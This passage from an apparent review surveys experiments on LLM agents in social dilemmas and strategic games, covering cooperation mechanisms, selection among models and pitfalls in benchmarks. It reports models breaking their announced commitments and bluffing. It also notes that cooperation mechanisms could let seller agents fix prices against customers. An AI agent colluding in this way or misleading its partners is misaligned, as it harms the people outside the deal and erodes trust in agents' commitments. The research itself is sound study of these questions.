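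For larger models, the kind of game seems to matter more: they usually settle when everyone can do the same thing, and struggle when they have to divide roles or resources without talking. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, in groups of five playing a Stag Hunt that succeeds if at least three agents choose the stag. The agents acted in turn and announced their choices, but the researchers secretly reversed some of the announcements. The agents' original choices would still have met the threshold in 97% of rounds when one agent in five had its choice reversed, and in 78% when four in five did. In the dining-philosophers problem, GPT-5.2 also avoided deadlock when the agents acted in turn, but not always when they acted at once.

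Newer models may be better at dividing roles. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in the anti-coordination games of Sinishaw and colleagues. But that study did not test several agents competing repeatedly for forks or capacity, where older models failed most clearly. Lorè and colleagues leave open whether larger or reasoning-focused models alternate as Qwen and Granite did.

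## Mixed groups and selection among models

Most of the tests described so far used copies of one model for every player. In practice, people choose different models for their agents, and a model that does well among its copies can do badly among others. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a stark example of this in the Diner's Dilemma. Five agents eat together, split the bill equally, and each order a cheap or an expensive meal. Each earns 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. But whatever the others order, a diner does better with the expensive meal, because the others pay most of its price. Before ordering, each agent announces what it will order, but it can then order something else.

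| Group of five | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick | 2.99 |
| Five copies of GPT-5.2 | 2.00 |
| One Llama among four GPT-5.2 | Llama 0.82, GPT-5.2 2.37 |
| One Llama among four Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 0.02, Claude 2.62 |
| One Claude among four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 for both |

Llama earns more than GPT-5.2 when each plays with its own copies, but far less when it is the only Llama agent in a group of GPT-5.2 agents. The gap appears in the first round and lasts for all ten.

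Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else (0.23 among GPT-5.2 and −0.10 among Claude), which fits their explanation. But in groups of its own copies, Llama broke 98% of its announcements, typically by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, so it seems unlikely to rely on what others announce. A habit of ordering cheap meals would explain much of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the game. It was at most 0.45 points in a public goods game and below 0.40 in three others.

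A model's payoff in a social dilemma depends on the other players, so its score applies only to a given population of partners.

### The metagame and one step of selection

People who choose between models are playing a game, called the metagame. Its actions are the available models, and its payoffs are what those models earned against each other. If users switch to models that earn more, each model faces a different mix of partners, which changes its score.

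Suppose two invented models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8. Reciprocator cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good. Defector always defects. In the average payoff, the first round has a weight of 0.2 and all later rounds together have 0.8. Against Defector, Reciprocator earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 0.8. Defector earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 1.4.

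| Payoff to | Against Reciprocator | Against Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 2 | 0.8 |
| Defector | 1.4 | 1 |

Replicator dynamics is a rule by which the share of a strategy grows when it earns more than the average. In one common version, each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose half of the users start with each model. Reciprocator earns (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4 on average and Defector earns (1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2. Reciprocator's new share is

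0.5e^0.14 / (0.5e^0.14 + 0.5e^0.12) ≈ 0.505.

It gains half a percentage point in one step. As it spreads, it meets more copies of itself and its lead grows. After 1,000 steps, nearly everyone uses it.

The outcome depends on the starting shares, however. If Reciprocator's share is x, it earns 0.8 + 1.2x and Defector earns 1 + 0.4x, so they earn the same at x = 0.25. If Reciprocator had started with a fifth of the users instead of half, the same rule would have eliminated it. In the one-shot version of the game, where Reciprocator simply cooperates, Defector always earns 1 point more and wins from any mixed starting point.

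### Six models and four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues built a metagame of this kind from real models for CoopEval, a benchmark they presented at ICML 2026. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted separately. They ran every possible match-up three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions. In every prompt, they told the model to maximise its own points. The model replied with a probability for each action and software then drew the action, so the models did not have to randomise themselves, which they do poorly.

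Two of the four dilemmas are familiar: the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, and a public goods game in which three players each get back half of what they contribute.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. A seller therefore earns more by naming 4 against a price of 5, then 3 against 4, and so on until both name 2. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if the investor trusts and the partner shares, and 4 if the investor doesn't trust and the partner doesn't share. If the investor trusts but the partner keeps the returns, the partner earns 20 and the investor earns nothing.

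Without help, the models almost always defected, averaging 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The researchers then changed the rules around the games in four ways.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller variant, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
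- **Mediation.** Each player can let a mediator choose its action. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players agree in advance on payments between them that depend on their actions.

In the last two, the models write the mediators and contracts themselves, and a vote picks one proposal. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates. A good contract might make each player pay 2 points to the other whenever the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player keeps 2 points. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3 but pays 2, leaving 1, while the cooperator earns 0 but receives 2. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and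 defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller reputation variant each have an equilibrium that yields that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if future rounds are likely enough. The proof uses the same kind of threat as the folk theorem, which is that everyone falls back on the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. Players would want to carry out this threat if someone did depart, a property called subgame perfection.

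The simpler reputation variant guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker because players might not want to carry out its threats. One reason is that a record of a stranger's moves doesn't show whether a past defection was selfish or a deserved punishment. The proof for repetition and full reputation also gives only this weaker guarantee when the history is limited to three rounds, as in the experiments.

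### Three measures and what they found

The first of CoopEval's three measures is a model's average payoff over all match-ups, which amounts to assuming that users are spread evenly over the six models. The second, called fitness, is the payoff a model would earn against the population reached after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from that even spread.

The third measure, deviation ratings, starts from a joint pattern of choices in which no user would gain by switching to one fixed model. It then ranks models by how little a user would lose by switching to them. Adding a near-copy of a model would shift a plain average but doesn't affect this ranking, which is useful in a test that includes Gemini 3 Flash twice. Only the plain average works for reputation, because partners change every round and the results can't be sorted into match-ups.

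The table rescales the published payoffs for each game to the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average of the four | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not measured |
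| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts have the best average, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. Mediation does as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition does better than both in the Trust Game.

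The ranking of the models also changes with the mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under repetition (0.650) and contracts (1.138) but the least under both kinds of reputation, where Qwen3-30B earned the most. (A score can exceed 1 because one player can gain at the others' expense.) Under deviation ratings, a version of Gemini ranked first or tied for first in all four settings where the measure applies, and GPT-4o ranked last.

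### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it, and constant defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms. The mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to assume about the others before cooperating makes sense.

Under the contract above, an agent can cooperate without assuming anything about the other players, since cooperating gives it a higher payoff whatever they do. Under repetition, it has to expect its partner to reciprocate. Under reputation, it has to expect strangers to look at its record, interpret the record as intended and act on it. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

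Contracts and mediation also need only one good proposal per group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, so groups almost always had a sound option to vote for. Under repetition, every agent has to work out a strategy for itself. Mediation falls in between, because each agent must still choose to delegate after the group has chosen a mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do so, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

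Reputation failed early as a way to sustain cooperation. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all models except the two Gemini models free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the Traveler's Dilemma at least half the time. Models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so early defection could spread through the group. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of what reputation is meant to achieve.

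Another result suggests that the models weren't following the logic of the theorem. A reputation is worth more the longer the game is likely to last. Yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2.

The order of the mechanisms nearly reverses in Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. The two reputation variants scored highest, with 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 points, and contracts scored lowest of the mechanisms, with 4.33. In Stag Hunt an agent only needs some reason to expect cooperation, and a contract may just give weaker models something else to get wrong. Contracts would therefore be a poor choice for a coordination game if picked for their average over four social dilemmas.

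### What selection changed

Selection raised the average from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition, and to almost 1 under mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, it lowered an already low average from 0.072 to 0.021. These averages changed because simulated users switched models, not because any model learned. As in the worked example, models that cooperate with each other gain users under repetition, but cooperative models lose users in one-shot games. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often, and it nearly disappeared from the population.

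A model that earns well at first may do worse as the population changes. In one simulation of a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff while users were evenly spread, but finished second from last. Tewolde and colleagues chose a dramatic simulation to show. Averaged over the three repetitions of this experiment, Qwen3-30B fell only from first place to third. Its average payoff over those repetitions was 1.78 points. Three players who all cooperate earn 1.5 points each, and no group can average more, so part of Qwen3-30B's income must have come from other players. It can keep earning that income only while suitable partners remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts.

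### Strategies written for hundreds of users

CoopEval's groups have two or three players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses much larger ones, which would be slow and expensive if a model chose every move. In its first version (February 2026), six models instead wrote strategies and then turned them into programs. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies with an "exploitative" attitude and 512 with a "collective" one. In every game, players cooperate or defect in each of 20 rounds, and they know how many rounds there will be.

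Groups of 4 to 256 members played three games: a public goods game that doubles contributions, a threshold game in which everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes, and a game in which a shared stock, such as a fishery, collapses if everyone takes too much.

Newer models produced worse group outcomes than older ones when users asked for individual gain. In the public goods game, groups of exploitative programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff. In the fishery, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did close to the worst possible unless most programs were collective, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better.

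Much of this difference may come from how well the models follow instructions. Mistral 7B's exploitative and collective programs were almost identical, so its groups did tolerably well even with exploitative instructions. When every user asked for collective behaviour, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model to get the most out of the fishery at all group sizes. A model that follows instructions well will do more harm for a selfish user and more good for a cooperative one. However, six models from six developers are too few to separate the effect of instruction-following from that of the models' age.

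Some failures came from miscoordination rather than selfishness. In the threshold game, several of GPT-5 Mini's programs assumed that players would take turns contributing, for example that even-numbered players would contribute in even-numbered rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schemes and the other programs did not include them, so GPT-5 Mini's programs defected to punish players for missing their turn. This led to very poor results in groups of 16 or more.

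The researchers also simulated how users might choose a model and an attitude. They spread 512 users evenly over the 12 combinations. In every generation, programs played in random groups, the 64 most successful users kept their choice, and the rest copied others, with higher-payoff choices more likely to be copied. One in ten of the copied choices then changed at random. The table gives the choice that most often had the largest share of users at the end of the 100 simulations. It also gives the final population's position in the range from the worst group payoff to the best.

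| Game | Groups of 4 | Payoff achieved | Groups of 64 | Payoff achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | 20% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Threshold game | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, exploitative (50 each) | 52% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Fishery | Gemini 2.5 Flash, collective (91) | 73% | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98) | 5% |

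Group size matters for two reasons. A contributor to the public good gets half of its contribution back in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to end up together by chance in small groups. If half of all users chose the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four would be all-collective, and in the fishery such a group earns far more than the others and attracts many imitators. An all-collective group of 64 would almost never form.

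### One table or many

Huynh and colleagues found another effect of population size in their collective-risk game. In this game, six players try to reach a shared target, and if they miss it when the risk is high, they probably lose their savings. The researchers ran 1,500 games that mixed two models in the same group, covering every possible split of the six players.

Adding a different model to a group could make it miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B did so in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's players give exactly the fair share, which leaves no surplus when Qwen skips the last round. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which give slightly more than they need to, reached the target with one Qwen in all 30 games. A single Grok 4.20, which gives far more than it needs to, was enough to get five Qwens to the target in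 25 of 30 games.

Within any group of six, a player who gives less earns more, because all six share the same success or failure and the same lottery and differ only in what they kept. The researchers used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which agents can switch models. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another's and switches to that agent's model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other agent earns. For a 1-point difference, the probability is 73%. New models rarely enter the population.

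In a population of six, which forms a single table, this process favoured Qwen, the smallest contributor relative to its tablemates. At a risk of 90%, the models it selected would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model were equally common. In a population of 30 that forms random tables of six, the process favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. At a risk of 10%, it favoured Qwen in both populations.

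As a rough example, suppose the risk is 90%, each Gemini agent gives 20 of its 40 units, each Qwen agent gives 18, and their group succeeds 11 times in 30. Each Gemini agent then averages 8.6 units and each Qwen agent 9.5. If these six agents are the whole population, Qwen looks like the better model.

When 29 of 30 agents are Gemini and one is Qwen, each Gemini meets Qwen at only 5 of every 29 tables. It earns the full 20 at the others, so it averages about 18, nearly twice what Qwen gets. Qwen still outscores everyone at its own table, but the comparison now includes agents at other tables. Huynh and colleagues found that the change already occurs with seven or eight agents.

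Gemini doesn't have an advantage when it is rare. Groups of one Gemini and five Qwens never reached the target in 30 games, so at a 90% risk the Gemini would average 2 units, slightly less than its partners. A population that had already settled on Qwen would need to gain several Geminis by chance before the larger payoff appeared.

### From simulated selection to markets

Neither the results that favour cooperative models nor the large-group results that favour selfish ones support a general forecast of which models competition will favour. Two of the experiments used almost the same game and had opposite results. The public goods game has three players in CoopEval and four in the small-group version in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, and in both a contributor gets back half of what it gives. After selection, CoopEval's players earned 1.497 points out of a possible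 1.5 when the game was repeated, while the population in the other study achieved only 20% of the possible gain.

The studies differ in nearly everything else. CoopEval's models choose each move, have the same instruction to maximise their own points, and don't know which round is the last. In the other study, programs choose the moves, half the users start with an exploitative instruction, and everyone knows there are 20 rounds, so backward induction rules out cooperation. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

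Anyone making a forecast would first have to justify the choice of models, because replicator dynamics can only redistribute users among the models included. None of the models in CoopEval was built to exploit the others, but a developer who saw a population of trusting agents might well build one that does. In the collective-risk simulations, removing a single candidate changed the winner.

Users care about price, speed and coding ability as well as payoffs, so a model could gain most of the market while playing social dilemmas badly. Users may also be unable to see what other people's agents earn. The high scores for contracts also depend on somebody enforcing them, and a company that enforced contracts might affect cooperation more than the choice of model does.

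The outcome also depends on the rule for copying. A later version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (May 2026) covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini and varies how strongly users react to differences in payoff. In the public goods game with groups of four, strong reactions cut the share of users with a collective attitude from 53% to 18% and the payoff from 71% to 49% of the possible range. In the fishery, the share of collective users fell from 61% to 12%, but the payoff rose from 83% to 94% because users had moved to Gemini's selfish programs, which manage the stock well in small groups. Even if a market did select for selfish instructions, the result for the group would depend on how the chosen model implements them. The winners in the collective-risk game also stayed the same under stronger selection but changed when selection was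 weak.

In these studies, "cooperative" means cooperative towards the other players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the players are two sellers who cooperate by both keeping the price at 5, which their customers would call price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. A market that rewarded agents for what they earn from one another could select for it, and it would appear in the payoff tables as full cooperation.

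## What a benchmark result supports about multi-agent behaviour

People who choose a model for their agents usually can't watch it play against every partner it will meet. They have a published score instead, for example that model M cooperated in 50% of its decisions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It is tempting to conclude that systems built on M will cooperate about half the time. That conclusion needs four premises:

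1. The score reflects the model, not the software, settings and analysis around it.
2. An average over rounds describes the behaviour.
3. Good play in a familiar game shows that the model understands the incentives and would respond sensibly to new ones.
4. The game resembles the situation in which people will use the model.

Each premise has failed in at least one published test, though none fails everywhere.

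### Empty replies recorded as moves

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own benchmark against the models' raw replies and withdrew much of what they had first reported. Seven models played 1,855 games in February 2026, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, a bluffing game and an auction. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used all of them before it reached an answer.

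The software recorded these empty replies as moves instead of flagging them as errors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it counted them as defections, and they made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, or 78%. Even if Kimi K2 had cooperated every time it answered, its cooperation rate would have been only 22%. The first version of the paper attributed "strategic defection timing" to the model. In the auction, the software filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

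The bluffing game shows how such an error can be mistaken for a theoretical result. Each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns more, but the other player can challenge it, gaining 4 points if the claim was a bluff and losing 2 if it was honest. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge earns 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero at p = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players who draw 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so players who draw 3 or less bluff two thirds of the time.

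The first version used different payoffs from those in the software to calculate a target of 34% for these low draws, and reported that the models converged to it. That apparent convergence came largely from the default move, a claim of 1, which is never a bluff. This default had replaced 99.5% of Kimi K2's replies and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the genuine replies, the bluffing rate on low draws moved between 48% and 64% and did not settle at either target.

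The default moves also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. In the bluffing game, opponents playing the default moves were easy to beat, which raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the forced defections lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points.

An empty reply is a failure to answer, not a decision to defect. A company that sets the same token limit will also see these failures, but their effect on partners depends on what its software does next. Deleting the empty replies may also bias the results, because a reasoning model probably runs out of tokens most often in the situations that are hardest for it, and the moves that are left may not be typical. It is better to raise the limit and report the remaining failures for each model.

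The audit invalidated some results but recovered another. When only genuine replies were counted, the models cooperated in 89% to 95% of their moves throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the original record showed a decline to 76%.

A game's wording can also affect the result, as Cobben and colleagues showed using stories and bare payoff tables. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the bluffing game, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate on low draws rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. Only the original wording used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, so the cause of GPT-4o mini's change is uncertain. The first version of the paper reported no bluffing under the new wordings because the analysis program read the moves from an empty field.

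### A horizon that nobody knew

Even with clean data, the Prisoner's Dilemma in this benchmark has no equilibrium against which to measure the models' play. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the current round number and not how many rounds would follow, so the models did not know which round was the last. The first version compared them with constant defection, which is the equilibrium outcome when players do know.

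The models were not told the probability of another round either. With the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), constant mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the players put that probability at one half or more. Nobody measured what probability the models assumed. A cooperation rate of 90% could therefore be equilibrium play or a mistake that lowered their payoffs, depending on that assumption. To compare the models' play with equilibrium, an experimenter has to state a continuation probability in the prompt and have the software continue games with that probability.

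### Counting games, not decisions

A score can also reflect luck. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 57.2%.

To distinguish that from an even match, an experimenter must estimate the win rate to within 7.2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over n games misses the true rate by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Setting ε to 0.072 and this limit to 5% gives n = 356 games per pairing. The benchmark had 10 to 18 games per pairing, and even 18 games guarantee only an estimate within 32 points, with 95% probability.

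Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate of 356 games, while the usual normal approximation gives about 185. But with 185 games an experimenter would miss a real 50-point difference about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 380, so 356 is a reasonable estimate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun pooled each model's games against all partners to calculate its ratings and make no claims about single pairings. Even the pooled ratings have a typical standard deviation of 40 points.

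The whole project cost about $80. At that rate, running enough games for one type of game, 356 for each of the 21 pairings of different models, would cost roughly $320, although longer replies from reasoning models would raise the price.

These calculations use the number of games as the sample size because decisions within a game depend on each other. Suppose 100 pairs play 15 rounds each, which gives 3,000 decisions, and half of the decisions are cooperative. If the decisions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.8 percentage points. But if each pair settles on AA or BB in the first round and stays there, the other 14 rounds add no information. The effective sample size is then 100, and the margin is 9.8 points.

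Most games lie somewhere in between. If any two decisions in the same game have a correlation of ρ, then m decisions from one game are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 decisions per game and a correlation of 0.5, a whole game is worth about two decisions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun allow for this by resampling: they draw whole games at random from the record, with repeats, recompute the estimate and do this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

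### Two populations with the same average

Even if the apparatus works and the sample is large, a cooperation rate of 50% can come from very different behaviour. The table shows four populations playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Population | Cooperation rate | Mean payoff per round | Switching rate | Each player's total | What follows AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
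| Every pair switches together between AA and BB | 50% | 2 | 100% | 20 | BB |
| Half the pairs always play AA, half always BB | 50% | 2 | 0% | 30 or 10 | AA |
| Every pair alternates between AB and BA | 50% | 2.5 | 100% | 25 | AA never occurs |
| Every player tosses a coin | 50% | 2.25 | 50% on average | 22.5 on average | All four outcomes equally likely |

The mean payoff distinguishes the coin-tossers and the pairs that take turns from the others, but it can't distinguish the alternating pairs from the divided population. A count of outcomes over the whole population can't either, since half of all rounds are AA and half are BB in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to follow each pair, for example by recording how often it switches or how much each player earns in total.

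Forecasts for the two populations differ. After a round of AA, an alternating pair will play BB, while a cooperating pair in the divided population will play AA again. A user who joins the alternating population will get 20 points, but in the divided population the user will get 30 or 10, depending on the pair.

The two cases also need different remedies. Alternating pairs need something that steadies their play, as one-sentence messages did for the small models that Lorè and colleagues studied. In the divided population, play is already steady and half of the pairs already cooperate, so applying a remedy to everyone could disturb the pairs that need no help. A designer should find the pairs stuck at BB and change how they start, perhaps with a contract that rewards cooperation in the first round.

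The average is enough for someone who runs thousands of pairs and cares only about the total, as long as nothing changes. If they want to improve the result or change the partners, they need to know how the agents respond to each other, which the average doesn't show.

### Matching the group but not its members

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in real data between the average and the behaviour that produces it. Language models repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. In one version, each of 625 players had four neighbours on a grid. Every round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned, then chose between "green" (cooperate) and "brown" (defect).

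Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human group. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On the grid, its agents cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people. The researchers picked Llama 4 because it matched best, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen in advance.

The match was much weaker for individuals. Individual cooperation rates on the grid had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and only 7 among the Llama agents. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, Llama was further from the human distribution than even a crude null model in which all players cooperate independently with the same fixed probability.

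The researchers also estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. After a cooperative move, the Llama agents' probabilities of cooperating again on the grid were typically about 40 percentage points away from people's. After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Surrounding defectors with cooperative neighbours would therefore push people and Llama agents in opposite directions, even though the two groups had similar cooperation curves.

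Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who choose at random reduced the 40-point error to about 26 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a matching average may be enough to forecast the same average under similar conditions. To predict the effect of an intervention, a researcher also has to match the range of individuals and the rules they follow.

### Games that no model has seen before

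Most of the games in this literature are famous. A model's training data may include thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and removing the game's name from the prompt leaves the familiar payoffs in place. The model's good play could therefore come from memory, in which case it might not carry over to new incentives.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They generated random payoff tables for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and asked the model for a mixed strategy for each player. The model handled textbook games well but solved only 34% of the random games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

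Nie and colleagues score an answer by its exploitability, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If p and q are the two players' mixed strategies and A is the table of payoffs to the row player, exploitability is

maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ.

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q, and the second is the least the column player could hold the row player to, given p. The two are equal only at an equilibrium. A result counts as a success if the difference between them, divided by twice the range of payoffs, is below 0.10.

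Matching pennies shows how generous this criterion is. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins a point from the column player if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. In equilibrium both choose heads half the time. If the row player chooses heads 60% of the time, the column player can always show tails and win 0.2 points a round on average. That gives a score of 0.2/4 = 0.05, which counts as a success, as would any share of heads between 30% and 70%. The model also had four attempts at each game, and only the best counted.

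A 34% success rate is poor on such a lenient test. A simple rule that picks the single action with the best worst-case payoff solved 72% of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate to 10%.

The result could also have explanations other than memory. A textbook game like the Prisoner's Dilemma can be solved by naming one action, but the random games often required exact probabilities. The model also had to answer in a strict format without first writing out its working. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so its score of about 1% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

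After training on solved games with two and three actions, the same small model solved 61% of the five-action games, or 33% if only its first answer counts. Trained models also solved 95% of three-action games that had been enlarged to 12 actions per player by adding dominated actions, but only about 1% of ordinary 12-action games. They had evidently learned to discard dominated actions, but not to solve large games in general.

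### How close the best models come to equilibrium

Newer and larger models do far better. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator of card games with betting, hidden hands and branching rules. The generator can produce a new game on demand, so a model can't have memorised the solution. Twelve models, three of them from September 2026, played over 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither could win through better cards.

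The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal and a 95% interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other action would have earned more on average against the equilibrium opponent.

This is strong evidence that the best models can work out incentives they have not seen before, but it does not quite show that they play the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, and no single move is a mistake, but an opponent who noticed the habit could win every round. Shadarevian and colleagues report that the models typically don't randomise as an equilibrium requires, and that the strongest almost always give the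 same answer to the same situation. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this, but they hold the model's other moves at equilibrium, so the figure may understate what a patient opponent could win.

Equilibrium play can also be the wrong response to a real opponent. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the worst card bluffs 9 times in 13. It then bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff. It ranked first overall but did worse than average in that game.

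Some models respond well to an opponent's strategy when they are told what it is. In five solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against programs and scored their responses from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when the prompt included the program's strategy, and 0.81 and 0.71 when it didn't. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both cases.

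The ranking also agreed closely with the results in ten new betting games (a rank correlation of 0.96) and in six other new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation (0.95 for the six combined). So the third premise fails for a small model answering without written reasoning but largely holds for the best models of late 2026, at least in small games. The researchers could solve only two of the benchmark's 16 hardest games.

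But these results measure skill and don't show whether a model would cooperate. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can gain by cooperating and every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, whereas payoffs in Stag Hunt or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depend heavily on which equilibrium the players reach. A model can analyse such a game perfectly and still defect because it predicts that its partner will, or cooperate because it was prompted to be fair. Each match in the tournament was also a single deal, which gave a model little chance to learn about the other player.

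### Actions, reasons and messages

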